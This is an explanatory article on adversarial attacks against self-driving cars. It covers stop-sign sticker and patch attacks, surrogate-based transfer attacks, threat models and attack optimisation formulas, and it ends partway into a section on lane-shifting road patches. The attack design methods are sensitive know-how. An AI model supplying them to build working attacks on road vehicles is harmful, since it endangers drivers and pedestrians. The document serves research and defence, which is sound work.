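# Adversarial attacks on self-driving cars: misleading perception and planning

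## How a self-driving car decides, and where it can be misled

A self-driving car uses software to do some or all of its steering, accelerating and braking. The software works from cameras and other sensors, and neural networks trained on large collections of images or recorded drives do much of the interpreting. A small, deliberate change to a neural network's input can produce a badly wrong output, and this weakness is well documented. An adversarial attack exploits it, or a related weakness in the software that chooses the car's manoeuvres. The attacker alters what the car senses, or the situation it must respond to, to make it do what the attacker wants, such as drive past a stop sign or brake hard on an empty road.

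Most research on such attacks dates from after 2017. *SoK* ("systematization of knowledge"), a 2022 review by Shen, Wang and colleagues, collected 53 papers from the field's first five years. More than 86% of this work targeted perception, the part of the software that identifies what is around the car. Perception is only one stage in the car's decision-making, though, so an error there may or may not affect braking.

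### One stop sign, stage by stage

Suppose a car is travelling at 30 miles per hour towards a junction with a stop sign. Its software is modular, meaning that separate programs handle separate stages and pass their results along. *Architecture 1.0*, the documentation of the open-source driving system Autoware, describes a typical layout: sensing, map, localisation, perception, planning, control and an interface to the vehicle.

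A self-driving car first senses its surroundings. Cameras provide a stream of images. Lidar, which measures distance by timing reflected laser pulses, produces a three-dimensional cloud of points, and radar adds the distance and speed of objects. Localisation software compares these readings with a stored map to estimate where the car is.

The detector then takes a camera image and returns a list of boxes, each with a label such as "stop sign" and a confidence score. It is unreliable at a distance even without an attack. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, filmed stop signs from the driving lane and ran the video through four detectors. One of them, YOLO v3, missed an unaltered sign in every frame at 40 to 45 metres, found it in 80.1% of frames at 20 to 25 metres, and found it in every frame at closer range.

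Because detections flicker, the next program is a tracker, which links detections across frames and keeps an object in memory when the detector briefly misses it. It passes on a steadier list of objects with their positions and movements. Sensor fusion combines camera, lidar and radar data into one estimate of the surroundings, though where in the chain this happens varies by design. In an example from the robotaxi company Waymo (2021), the cameras detect a stop sign, and the lidar data help to establish whether it is only a reflection in a shop window.

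Prediction software forecasts where other road users will go over the next few seconds. Stop signs matter here too, including those that face other drivers. A Waymo car's map records whether the crossing traffic at a junction has a stop sign (Waymo, 2020), so the car can notice early when a vehicle on the side road is approaching too fast to stop.

All of this goes to the planner, the software that chooses the car's manoeuvre and path from the perceived scene. *Class Architecture and Overview*, which documents the planner in Apollo, the Chinese company Baidu's open driving system, lists the planner's inputs as the route, the obstacles with their predicted paths, the state of any traffic lights, the car's own position and condition, and a detailed map. One obstacle can have several predicted paths, each with a probability. The planner outputs a trajectory, a series of points along a path with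 a speed, an acceleration and a time attached to each. At our junction the speeds should fall to zero at the stop line. The control software turns the trajectory into steering, throttle and brake commands, the car moves, and the sensors take new readings. An attacker therefore has to mislead a system that repeats this loop many times on the way to the junction, with a slightly different view each time.

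Tampering with a stop sign could endanger one vehicle but not another, depending on how each uses its map and cameras. In Autoware's rule-based software, the decision to stop starts with the map. According to Autoware's *Stop line*, the module that handles stop lines uses only lines that the map links to a stop sign. If someone covered the real sign with a bin bag, a car with an accurate map and the right location would still have its instruction to stop. Tesla's *Traffic Light and Stop Sign Control*, a page from the Model S owner's manual, describes a feature that uses GPS and map data but relies heavily on the cameras, since even the latest maps leave out some signs. If no red stop line appears on the driver's display, the car does not slow down.

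### When one model does the whole job

Modular systems can have problems where one module passes its output to the next. Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, point out that engineers may tune a detector to score well on measures only weakly related to planning, and that the planner may then work from a simplified summary that lacks some of the information in the original sensor data. *A Survey on End-to-End Autonomous Driving Training* (2026) notes that errors also propagate from one module to the next. An end-to-end driving model replaces these modules with one learned model that maps sensor data to a path or to controls.

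End-to-end designs are now in use on the road, although Shen and colleagues described them in 2022 as suitable only for demonstrations. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) dates the turning point to 2024, when version 12 of Tesla's Full Self-Driving replaced thousands of lines of hand-written rules with a single neural network. The company comma, which develops the open-source driver-assistance system openpilot, says in its release notes for *openpilot 0.11* that it began shipping end-to-end models in 2021.

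Guan and colleagues stress that many current end-to-end systems still compute objects, maps or occupied space internally. They count these systems as end-to-end because training shapes all of these parts around the final driving behaviour. Some projects use AI planning alongside rule-based software. Autoware's *Architecture design* describes this combination for version 2.0, with a selector that will check candidate trajectories and pick one. The selector does not run yet in release 2.0.0.

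To judge an attack on a modular car, researchers can check whether the detector's list of objects includes the stop sign. An end-to-end model may have no such list, or may have one that does not affect the driving. In openpilot 0.11, the model still predicts lane lines and road edges, but the software uses them only for display. An attack that shifts the displayed lane lines therefore does not necessarily move the car, and researchers must check the path or the steering command to see whether it worked.

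Lopez Pellicer, Angelov and Suri, in *Securing (Vision-Based) Autonomous Systems*, expect the move to end-to-end driving to raise the risk, because camera input may then directly control the vehicle's behaviour. This is plausible, but a model that learned to stop by imitating human drivers may also respond to the painted line, the shape of the junction and the cars ahead, so hiding the stop sign would remove only some of the cues it uses.

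### Three kinds of target

News reports, and sometimes research papers, use the term "self-driving cars" for three quite different kinds of system on which attacks are tested.

The most widespread form of driving automation is driver assistance in cars on sale. The standards body SAE International grades automation from Level 0 to Level 5, and most of these systems are Level 2, which means the car steers and controls its speed while the driver watches the road and stays ready to take over. Tesla tells drivers in its manual that they are responsible for deciding whether to stop at a junction, whatever the car does. Newer supervised systems can drive an entire trip, but Nebot and Berrio Perez still describe the human's role as monitoring and stepping in. An attack on such a car succeeds only if the driver also fails to correct the car's mistake in time.

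Robotaxis are Level 4 vehicles, which drive without a human driver inside a limited area or set of conditions. Waymo combines cameras, lidar and radar, and maps the stop signs in a new area before its cars begin operating there. Its cars also have independent collision-avoidance systems that can slow or stop them if the primary system does not respond. Tesla's robotaxi pilot, by contrast, relied on cameras alone. It began in Austin in June 2025 with a safety monitor in the passenger seat. An attacker who can fool a camera model is much closer to misleading a camera-only car than to misleading one with lidar.

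Researchers also use open software, chiefly Apollo, Autoware and openpilot. In *Adversarial Attacks on Autonomous Driving Systems in the Physical World*, Chi, Msahli and colleagues explain that researchers can run Apollo or openpilot, or drive a virtual car in a simulator, for far less than the price of a highly automated vehicle, and can repeat the trial as often as they like. Commercial systems are mostly closed to them. openpilot falls between the two groups, since anyone can read its code and drivers also use it on ordinary roads. A successful attack on Apollo or Autoware shows a flaw in that software as the researchers set it up. Finding out whether a Waymo or a Tesla shares the flaw requires a separate test.

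### What counts as an attack

An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered to make a learned model give a wrong output. In a laboratory, an attacker can edit an image's pixels directly, but on a road the attacker has to change the scene that the car's sensors record. Attackers usually do this with a patch, a printed or displayed pattern that is confined to one area of the scene and designed to mislead a model.

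A hiding attack, which Wang and colleagues call "object evasion", makes the system miss something that is there, such as the stop sign at our junction. An appearing attack makes the system detect something that is not there, such as a stop sign halfway along a clear road. Hiding attacks can cause collisions and traffic violations. Appearing attacks can cause sudden braking or keep a car stopped in the road for as long as the false obstacle lasts. Shen and colleagues list keeping a car stopped as a separate aim.

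Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *A Taxonomy of System-Level Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Autonomous Vehicles*, also distinguish model-level attacks, which produce an error in the model, from system-level attacks, which manipulate the car's environment so that the vehicle as a whole breaks one of its safety or functional requirements. Researchers accordingly report two kinds of success rate, which can differ greatly. Component-level success is the share of frames or scenes in which the attacked model errs. System-level success is the share of runs in which the whole vehicle, or the function the driver relies on, does the wrong thing.

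An attacker who breaks into the car's computers does not need to fool a model. By planting malware or injecting false messages into the car's internal network, the CAN bus, the attacker can overwrite the model's output or command the brakes. Shen and colleagues call these "cyber-layer" attacks and separate them from "physical-layer" attacks, which reach the software through the car's sensors. Using a laser to create false lidar points is a physical-layer attack. Their scheme also places GPS spoofing, the transmission of false satellite signals, in the physical layer, although it directly affects the car's estimate of its own position rather than its perception of the scene.

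To a driver, an accidental failure can look just like an attack. Tesla's manual, for example, warns that the car may wrongly detect a stop sign and slow down unexpectedly. Such mistakes show that a model can err in a given way, but an attacker also has to make the error happen at a chosen place, and reliably enough to be worth the effort.

### The argument in five premises

The claim that adversarial attacks endanger cars in traffic depends on five premises:

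1. Some input fools the model.
2. An attacker can produce that input physically on a road, where light, distance and angle keep changing.
3. An attacker can design it with the knowledge an attacker can get, which may be full, partial or limited to what shows from outside.
4. The model's error changes the manoeuvre.
5. The same holds for vehicles in use.

The same attack has to meet all five conditions. If a digital image fools one car's detector and a laser fools a different car's lidar, those two results together do not establish a working threat against either car.

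The support for these premises is very uneven. Hardly anyone disputes that some inputs fool the models. According to Shen and colleagues, the two main difficulties are getting a sticker or a laser to change the model's input in the right way, and getting the model's wrong output to cause a wrong manoeuvre. Evidence on the second was scarce when they wrote. Only 25.4% of the work they surveyed included any system-level test, and for camera object detection, the most studied target, the figure was 7.4%. Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues later filtered 9,748 search results by venue and relevance, and based their taxonomy of system-level attacks on 21 papers.

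Wang and colleagues took the most effective published stop-sign attacks and fed the measured detection rates into a simulated car with a tracker, planner and controls. The best attack had a 71.2% success rate against the detector, but the car still stopped for the sign in every run, at 25, 30 and 35 miles per hour, largely because the tracker had already registered it. A detector's error rate alone is therefore weak evidence about what the car will do. The same researchers then redesigned the attacks with the whole vehicle in mind and raised the violation rate by around 70%, so the earlier result doesn't prove that the car is safe.

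*Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024) reports that existing academic attacks worked 100% of the time against certain functions of commercial sign-recognition systems, but were much less effective overall than expected. One likely reason is that many of these systems use spatial memorization, which keeps a detected sign in memory until the car has passed the sign's position.

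Attacks on planning do not need the first premise, because the car may perceive everything correctly. At the junction, an attacker could drive up the side road fast enough for the prediction software to forecast a collision, which would keep the self-driving car waiting at the line. The attacker would be exploiting the planner's response to a real situation, but would still have to create that situation on a road, know enough to predict the response, and show that vehicles in use respond the same way. Shen and colleagues surveyed the field in 2022 and found no attack of this kind among the 50 aimed at modular systems.

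## What an attacker has to know

To make a car's software err, an attacker has to predict how it will respond to something on the road. The third premise is about whether attackers can learn enough to do that. The US standards agency NIST (2025) classifies attacks on machine learning partly by the attacker's knowledge.

### White-box, gray-box and black-box access

In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about the target model. *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (Demontis, Melis and colleagues, 2018) defines this as knowing the training data, the input features, the learning algorithm and its training objective, and the weights, which are the numbers the model has learned. With this knowledge, the attacker can run an exact copy of the model and calculate how changing any pixel would alter the output. White-box tests therefore show the defender a worst case.

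In a black-box attack, the attacker knows the system only from outside but may still be able to experiment on it, for example by showing a car a pattern and watching whether it brakes. Someone who owns the same model of car could do this many times on a private road, while someone attacking a robotaxi would get far fewer tries. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) studies a stricter version with no trials, in which the attacker designs the attack on other models and hopes it works on the target.

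Gray-box access means partial knowledge of the target system, but researchers use the term loosely. In the survey *Security of Deep Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2022), a gray-box attacker might see a driving agent's observations and rewards without knowing its learning algorithm. *The Outline of Deception* (2025) applies the term to traffic-sign attacks designed with full knowledge of one model and then tried on another. Many authors would call those attacks black-box, so "gray-box" success rates from different papers may not be comparable.

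All three labels come from work on single models, but a car runs many programs. A team that has a detector's weights but knows nothing about the tracker has white-box access to the detector and black-box access to the rest of the car.

### What there is to know about a car

| Knowledge | What it makes possible | How an outsider can get it |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Calculating which changes to an image cause an error | Downloading an open model; extracting the software from a purchased car, which is much harder |
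| Architecture (the model's type and layout) | Choosing similar models to practise on | Published papers, open code |
| Sensor timing | Matching false laser pulses to a lidar's scan | Technical documents, tests on a purchased sensor |
| Tracker rules | Working out how long an object must stay hidden, or a false one visible | Open code, repeated tests on a purchased car |
| Braking behaviour | Working out how far away the error must begin | Test drives, watching cars in traffic |
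| Planning rules | Setting up a real situation that makes the car stop or wait | Open code, documentation, owner's manuals |
| Visible habits | Predicting what the car will do at a particular place | Watching it, or riding in it |

Anyone who downloads openpilot or Autoware can read most of this directly. For a car with proprietary software, the lower rows of the table are much easier to fill in than the top one, because people can watch the car brake even if the company keeps its model weights secret.

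A fact as simple as braking distance can determine whether an attack is worth trying. In *AdROD*, Wu, Guo and colleagues (2026) fixed an adversarial patch to a stop sign and drove a camera towards it from 20 metres away. The patch had no effect on an undefended detector until the camera was 12 metres away. It then hid the sign in 78% of frames between 12 and 8 metres, and in every frame between 8 and 4 metres. A car travelling at 30 miles per hour and braking gently, at 3 metres per second squared, needs about 30 metres to stop, so it should already be braking when the patch starts to work. An attacker who knew only the detector might overlook this and count the result as a success.

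The rule for confirming a detection matters just as much. In a simulated test by the same team, the car began to stop once the detector had found the sign in three frames within a short period, two of them consecutive. An attack that hides the sign most of the time can still fail under that rule, because the detector needs to find the sign in only a few frames.

Some attacks also depend on the camera. *Invisible Triggers, Visible Threats!* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2025) describes posters that resemble the road surface and make a detector report a vehicle that isn't there. The detectors in the study use the geometry of the particular camera to estimate positions in three dimensions, so the team had to train a detector for their own camera before testing a printed poster. The poster worked 49.4% of the time in sunlight and 19.5% indoors, but the team had built the detector themselves, an advantage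 that an attacker facing an unfamiliar car would not have.

### Designing an attack on a surrogate

An attacker without the target's weights can practise on a surrogate, a model they can inspect. The usual method has three steps:

1. Choose one or more models that do the same job as the target. If no suitable model is available, train one on similar data.
2. Search for a single pattern that fools all of these surrogates, in many scenes and viewing conditions.
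3. Show the finished pattern to the target without adjusting it further.

The second step needs a loss, a number that measures how far the attack is from its goal. For a hiding attack, the loss might be the detector's confidence that the object is there. With *n* surrogates, the search is for the pattern *p* with the lowest average loss:

$$p^{*}=\arg\min_{p}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \mathbb{E}_{x,\tau}\Big[L_i\big(A(x,p,\tau)\big)\Big]$$

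Here *x* is a scene, *τ* is the set of conditions such as distance, angle and light, *A* is the resulting camera image with the pattern in it, *L<sub>i</sub>* is the loss on surrogate *i*, and 𝔼 is the average over scenes and conditions. *Use as Many Surrogates as You Want* (2025) gives the equivalent formula for image classifiers, where the attacker maximises the model's error and a limit on the change to each pixel keeps the image looking normal. A patch attack usually has no such limit but confines the change to one area.

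Researchers have devised many refinements, such as giving some surrogates more weight than others, but these may add little. *RAID* (2025), a benchmark for detectors of AI-generated images, cites a comparison of 13 attacks across 17 combinations of surrogates and targets, in which plain averaging matched or beat the more complex methods.

An attack designed on one system can also succeed on another, which is called transfer, because different models make related mistakes. One explanation, given in the review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), is that models trained on similar data often rely on the same faint statistical patterns, which help with ordinary images but which an attacker can alter. Each model also learns some patterns of its own, and attacks that exploit those tend to fail on other models, according to *Improving Adversarial Transferability via Model Alignment*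 (2023). An attacker can favour shared weaknesses by averaging over several surrogate models.

Demontis and colleagues put this in mathematical terms. A model's gradient is the direction in which a small change to the input raises its error fastest, together with how fast the error rises. If the attacker makes a small change of size *ε* along the surrogate's gradient, the target's error rises by approximately

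$$\Delta \approx \varepsilon\,\lVert g\rVert\cos\theta$$

where ‖*g*‖ is the size of the target's gradient and *θ* is the angle between the two gradients. The attack transfers well if the target is sensitive to small changes and the two models are sensitive in the same direction. If the gradients are at right angles, it achieves nothing. The approximation is only a guide for patches, which change part of the image a great deal, and the team tested it on handwritten digits, malware and faces rather than on driving.

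Shared training can make models vulnerable to more of the same attacks. In *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness*, Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues (2026) found that it took an average of 5.4 different attacks to compromise every model in a group of eight language models, but only 4.1 after all eight were trained further on the outputs of one model, DeepSeek-R1. If several carmakers built on the same vision model, one attack might likewise work on more of their cars, though nobody has measured this for driving systems.

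### AdvAD and its transfer figures

*Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (Zhu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) applies this method to object detectors in an attack called AdvAD. The team designed one patch on two surrogates: YOLOv5, which finds and labels objects in a single pass, and Faster R-CNN, which first proposes regions and then classifies them. The search automatically adjusts the balance between the two so that neither dominates. The team varied the training images and also blanked out random parts of the patch to discourage a design that depends on one small area. To test transfer, they kept a third detector, SSD, out of the design.

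The table gives each detector's mean average precision, a measure of detection accuracy from 0 to 100, on the MS-COCO image collection. A lower score means a stronger attack. The gray patch controls for the effect of covering part of the object.

| Patch | YOLOv5 | Faster R-CNN | SSD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gray | 58.89 | 46.95 | 56.89 |
| AdvPatch, an older attack designed on YOLOv5 alone | 25.24 | 33.57 | 37.47 |
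| AdvAD, designed on YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN | 23.61 | 29.27 | 32.08 |
| Variant designed on YOLOv5 and SSD | 33.09 | 33.87 | 21.00 |
| Variant designed on Faster R-CNN and SSD | 28.15 | 28.30 | 29.03 |
| Variant designed on all three | 22.91 | 29.40 | 30.65 |

Both AdvAD and the older AdvPatch transferred to SSD. With a single surrogate, AdvPatch cut SSD's score by about 19 points compared with the gray patch, and AdvAD cut it by about 5 more. On a second image collection, PASCAL VOC, AdvAD's advantage over AdvPatch was 2.5 points. The self-adjusting balance contributed almost nothing, since SSD scored 32.18 without it, which fits the comparison that *RAID* cites.

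All of these figures come from patches added digitally to images. Zhu and colleagues also printed patches and photographed them on vehicles and people, but they give example pictures rather than success rates. *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks via a Joint Multi-Objective and Multi-Model Optimization* (2026) reports physical tests of a related method, in which printed camouflage on a 1:18 scale model car had success rates of 66% to 73% against three families of detector.

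An attack can also transfer between models with very different designs. In *Identifying and Patching Vulnerabilities of Camera-LiDAR Based Autonomous Driving Systems*, Xie, Cardenas and Kantarcioglu (2025) designed an attack on BEVDet4D, a detector built from convolutional networks, which process an image through small local filters. They then tried it on BEVFormer, which uses a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. In simulated scenes, BEVFormer's average precision for cars fell from 0.24 to 0.07. They don't report results for a meaningless pattern as a comparison, so it is hard to say how much of the fall came from the attack's design.

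### A gray-box attack on driving agents

Detectors all do a similar job, which may help attacks transfer between them. End-to-end driving models differ more from one another. In *Adversarial Flow Matching for Imperceptible Attacks on End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Zeng, He and colleagues (2026) tried to overcome this difficulty by attacking a component that many of these models share. According to their abstract, the attacker needs to know only that the target contains a transformer.

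Their method requires more than that. The attacker must be able to compute gradients through the target's backbone, the part that turns an image into features for the rest of the model. This normally requires the backbone's weights. The attacker doesn't need the weights of the later part, which turns the features into a path.

The attack uses a generative model to redraw an ordinary camera image with slight differences. It searches for the differences that move the backbone's features as far as possible from their original values, especially in the lower part of the image, where the road is. The attacker doesn't need to know how the later part of the system uses these features, because a large enough distortion is likely to disturb the planned path.

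Zeng and colleagues tested the attack on TransFuser, which combines camera and lidar data, and SimLingo, which builds on a language model. They counted an attack as successful when the altered image led to a collision, a departure from the road or a large deviation from the lane. The success rate against TransFuser was 69% at busy junctions and 88% in ordinary highway driving. Against SimLingo it was 87% by day and 86% by night. In simulated drives with one altered frame in every ten, SimLingo completed an average of 17% of its route, down from 100% without an attack.

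Success rates fell sharply when the attacker no longer had the target's gradients. Images designed on SimLingo succeeded against TransFuser 12.8% of the time. Images designed on TransFuser succeeded against SimLingo 46.7% of the time, but all six attacks in that comparison scored between 45% and 51%, including a recolouring method that had reached at most 32% when designed on SimLingo itself. SimLingo may have reacted badly to disturbed images in general in those scenes. The results therefore support the claim that an attacker who has the backbone can succeed, but give much less support to the same claim about an attacker who knows only that the system contains a transformer.

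The attacker would also have to get the altered images into the car. The method changes the whole camera image and takes 6.7 seconds per image, so the tests represent an attacker who can tamper with the video feed. Zeng and colleagues suggest printing a version to put on roadside objects, but they did not test this.

An attacker might have a driving model's visual backbone if the developer started from a public one. *Beyond Crash* (2026) found that patches made for one version of a driving model still worked on another version with the same type of visual backbone but different decision layers. But *Off the Rails* (2026) tried 12 pairings of four end-to-end planners and found that attacks transferred partially within one family of models and hardly at all between families.

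### When more knowledge does not help

Knowing more about a fixed model usually helps an attacker fool it. This advantage is less reliable when the target is unknown or keeps changing, because an attack can fit the model it was designed on too closely. *UniAda* (2026) reports that three white-box attacks on one driving model all transferred weakly to a related model, and attributes this to their dependence on the first model's internal structure. Demontis and colleagues found that attacks designed on simpler surrogate models typically transferred better. A complex model's error varies irregularly as the input changes, so the search for an attack can settle on a weakness specific to that model.

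In the AdvAD results, having YOLOv5 among the surrogates was no advantage in attacking it. The patch designed on YOLOv5 and SSD left YOLOv5 with a score of 33.09, while the patch designed on Faster R-CNN and SSD, with no access to YOLOv5, left it with 28.15. This may be because the search for the first patch concentrated on SSD, where that patch did best.

Wu and colleagues tested their defence, AdROD, against attackers with different amounts of knowledge. AdROD generates new variants of a detector while the car is driving and combines their results. An attacker who knew only the original detector hid a stop sign from the defended system in 19.5% of images. An attacker who knew everything except the random numbers used at run time succeeded in 24.5% of images with a patch designed on two generated variants. With ten variants, the rate fell to 16.9%, lower than for the attacker who knew only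 the original detector. A pattern that fools ten detectors is harder to find than one that fools two, and the ten-variant patch did badly even against the original detector.

Knowing how the rest of the car works can help an attacker more than knowing the detector. In stop-sign tests by Wang, Luo and colleagues, attacks designed around the whole vehicle succeeded where attacks on the detector alone had failed. An attacker who exploits the planning rules may not need the detector's weights. PlanFuzz, a tool for testing planners, searches for harmless situations, such as objects left beside the road, that make a car stop needlessly even though it perceives everything correctly.

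### Should attack code and models be public?

Researchers differ in how much they release. Wang, He and colleagues published the code for their road posters. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues promise to release their code but will withhold the attack inputs because of the nature of the work.

The argument for withholding material is that publishing it saves attackers time and reduces the skill they need. Surrogate attacks depend on models that anyone can inspect, and AdvAD needed only well-known detectors and image collections. Secrecy also seems to protect some targets. The attack by Zeng and colleagues was much less effective without the target's gradients, and *Off the Rails* found almost no transfer between unrelated planners. A company that released its driving model's weights would give up that protection. However, none of this shows that publication has led to attacks on the road.

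Supporters of openness argue that secrecy is weak protection, because attackers can work around it and defenders may come to rely on it. The attack that transferred from BEVDet4D to BEVFormer, for example, needed no access to BEVFormer. Wu and colleagues assume that attackers know AdROD's design, following the principle in cryptography that a system should stay secure when everything but the key is public. This lets them report how much that knowledge helps the attacker. *AD²* (2026), which presents a method for detecting attacks on end-to-end models, assumes that attackers don't know how the detection works. Its results are promising, but they don't show how well the method would work if attackers did know.

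Closed systems also make it harder for outsiders to find faults. Xie and colleagues point out that researchers struggle to design or test defences for commercial cars without access to the cars' internals. In *Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks*, Cox and Bunzel (2025) propose testing a model with surrogates chosen for their similarity or dissimilarity to it. Testers need the manufacturer's cooperation to measure that similarity, because they have to compare the models' internal responses. The manufacturer could give them private access without publishing the model.

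Secrecy is most justified for the weights of end-to-end models and for finished attack patterns, which someone could use without understanding them. It is much less justified for tracker rules, braking distances and driving habits, because people can learn a good deal about those by testing a car they have bought or watching one in traffic. A manufacturer should therefore assume that attackers already know them.

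## Attacks on cameras

A printed pattern never reaches the car's model exactly as the attacker designed it. The printer reproduces only some colours, sun and shade alter them, and the camera adds noise. As the car approaches, the pattern grows from a few pixels across to hundreds, and its outline skews. To mislead the model on a road, an attacker must find a pattern that still works after these changes.

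In July 2017, Lu, Sibai and two colleagues at the University of Illinois argued in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* that existing methods could not produce altered signs that reliably fool a detector in a moving car. They altered 100 photographs of stop signs to fool the detector YOLO, printed them on office paper and photographed the prints. With the method that worked best at close range, YOLO detected 29% of the altered signs from half a metre away, compared with 65% of the unaltered ones. From 1.5 metres it detected 27% and 28%, so the alteration made almost no difference. The team then fixed larger prints to a real stop sign and drove towards it, and YOLO detected the altered signs in nearly every frame. They reasoned that a car taking a majority vote over recent frames would still detect the sign.

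Their patterns came from methods that fool a model on one fixed image and don't account for a changing view. Some coarser patterns, designed against a sign classifier, even worked better from further away. At half a metre, YOLO found 47% of these signs and 67% of the unaltered prints, while at 1.5 metres it found 7% and 30%. The paper ended with the question of whether anyone could design a pattern that works from most distances and angles.

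### Designing for many views at once

An answer came the same month. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, introduced expectation over transformation, which includes the changing view in the search for a pattern. The surrogate formula in the previous section already averages over viewing conditions in this way. The original version, for a single image classifier, is:

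$$x^{*}=\arg\max_{x'}\ \mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\Big[\log P\big(y_{\text{adv}}\mid t(x')\big)-\lambda\,d\big(t(x'),t(x)\big)\Big]$$

Here *x* is the original image or surface pattern, *x′* is an altered version, and *x*\* is the best altered version found. Each *t* is a transformation, such as a particular rotation, distance and brightness, drawn at random from the range *T*. *P* is the probability the classifier gives to *y*<sub>adv</sub>, the wrong label the attacker wants. The function *d* measures how different the altered and original versions look after the same transformation, *λ* is the weight of the penalty for that difference, and 𝔼 is the average over the transformations.

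Nobody can calculate this average over every possible view, so the search estimates it by sampling:

1. Draw a batch of random transformations and apply them to the current pattern.
2. Run the classifier on each resulting image.
3. Calculate which small change to the pattern would most improve the average result, make that change, and repeat with a new batch.

For objects they meant to print, Athalye and colleagues also sampled errors in printed colour, lighting changes and camera noise. The search therefore already covered the kinds of variation that appear in a real photograph of the printed object.

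In digital tests on 1,000 images, the classifier gave the attacker's chosen label in an average of 96.4% of random views. For simulated three-dimensional objects, the average was 83.4%. The team also 3D-printed a turtle and a baseball and took 100 photographs of each. The classifier labelled the turtle as a rifle in 82% of its photographs and the baseball as an espresso in 59%. A pattern that must work over a wider range of views generally needs a larger change to the object's appearance. The same method applied directly to road signs.

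### Stickers on a stop sign

Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, adapted the idea in a method they named RP2, for Robust Physical Perturbations. They doubted that computer-generated transformations capture everything that happens outdoors, so they added real photographs of signs in different conditions. They also confined the changes to sticker-shaped areas and penalised colours that a printer cannot reproduce:

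$$\delta^{*}=\arg\min_{\delta}\ \lambda\lVert M\cdot\delta\rVert_{p}+\mathrm{NPS}+\mathbb{E}_{x_i\sim X^{V}}\Big[J\big(f(x_i+T_i(M\cdot\delta)),\,y_{\text{adv}}\big)\Big]$$

The change in colour across the sign is *δ*, and *δ*\* is the best one found. The mask *M* is 1 where a sticker will go and 0 elsewhere. The first term, with weight *λ*, keeps the change small, as measured by the norm ‖·‖<sub>*p*</sub>. NPS, the non-printability score, rises as the colours move away from those a printer can produce. Each *x<sub>i</sub>* is an image of the sign from the collection *X<sup>V</sup>*, and *T<sub>i</sub>* warps the stickers to match the sign's position in that image. The loss *J* measures how far the output of the classifier *f* is from the attacker's label, *y*<sub>adv</sub>.

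Researchers put black and white stickers on a real, full-size stop sign and photographed it from 15 positions, between 5 and 40 feet away. Their classifier, trained on 17 types of American sign, classified it as a 45 mph speed limit sign in every photo. They then filmed the sign with a phone from a car moving at up to 20 mph, and the classifier gave the same wrong result in 84.8% of the sampled frames. Stickers designed for a second classifier succeeded from 80% of positions and in 87.5% of frames.

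They also altered the arrow on a printed right-turn warning sign, and the first classifier labelled it "stop" from 11 of the 15 positions. Its confidence ranged from 13% to 52%, so a system that discards uncertain results would ignore many of these labels.

None of these tests used self-driving software, and the team cropped each image to the sign by hand before classifying it. When they used looser, partly random crops, the stickers produced the intended label about 70% of the time on the first classifier and 60% on the second.

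The next objection concerned the cropping. In October 2017, Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017), in *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*, ran YOLO and a second detector, Faster R-CNN, on the RP2 team's own videos. Both detected the altered signs about as well as ordinary ones. Cropping a sign tightly and resizing it to a standard size removes most of the effect of distance and angle, which the pattern is supposed to withstand. A detector, by contrast, has to locate the sign, its boxes rarely fit exactly, and it also uses the surroundings. The paper concluded that there was no evidence of a physical pattern that could fool a detector.

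Three of the same four researchers provided that evidence within two months. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors*, Lu, Sibai and Fabry (2017) searched for a pattern that would lower Faster R-CNN's stop-sign score across frames from 12 videos. When added digitally to new videos, the pattern made the detector miss or mislabel the sign, and it also worked against YOLO. The team then printed three versions, stuck them to a real sign and drove past. Two fooled the detector only occasionally. The third, far more garish, did better, though poor contrast between the sign and the trees behind it may have helped. Eykholt and colleagues also reported that an improved RP2 could fool detectors without cropping. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* describes an extension of expectation over transformation that averages over Faster R-CNN's candidate boxes.

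The objectors were right about the patterns they tested, but wrong to suggest that changing distance and angle might make the whole problem unimportant in practice. Distance still limits these attacks, as the AdROD stop-sign tests showed. A later section covers how such patches affect a complete vehicle.

### Why hiding and inventing are different problems

A detector considers many overlapping boxes around a single object, and it reports the object if even one of them scores highly enough. A hiding attack therefore has to suppress them all. Lu, Sibai and Fabry did this by minimising the highest score in each frame, averaged over the frames:

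$$\Phi(p)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ \max_{b\in B_i(p)}\ s(b)$$

Here *p* is the pattern, *N* is the number of frames, *B<sub>i</sub>*(*p*) is the set of candidate boxes in frame *i* with the pattern present, and *s*(*b*) is the stop-sign score of box *b*.

An appearing attack needs only one convincing box, but the attacker has to decide what should be in it. The attacker writes a false label *y<sub>i</sub>*, which gives the invented object's type, position and size in frame *i*, and makes the detector's output *F<sub>i</sub>*(*p*) match it as closely as possible:

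$$\Psi(p)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ J\big(F_i(p),\,y_i\big)$$

*J* can be the loss the developers used to train the detector, since the attacker is adjusting a pattern so that the detector classifies it as an object.

An attacker hiding a stop sign has to overcome real evidence, such as the sign's shape and its place beside the road, and usually needs access to the sign itself. To fake a car on an empty road, the attacker has to supply all the evidence, but a picture of a car provides much of it. A hiding attack also has to work in nearly every frame, while a fake object only has to last until the tracker confirms it.

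### Shifting the lane

Attacks on lane keeping need a different loss function, because the attacker wants to change the shape of a line. In *Dirty Road Can Attack*, Sato, Shen and colleagues (2020) studied openpilot 0.7.0, released in December 2019. It detected the lane lines and steered down the middle. They designed a grey patch, resembling a dirty road repair, that makes the detected lane bend. The real lane lines stay visible on top of the patch.

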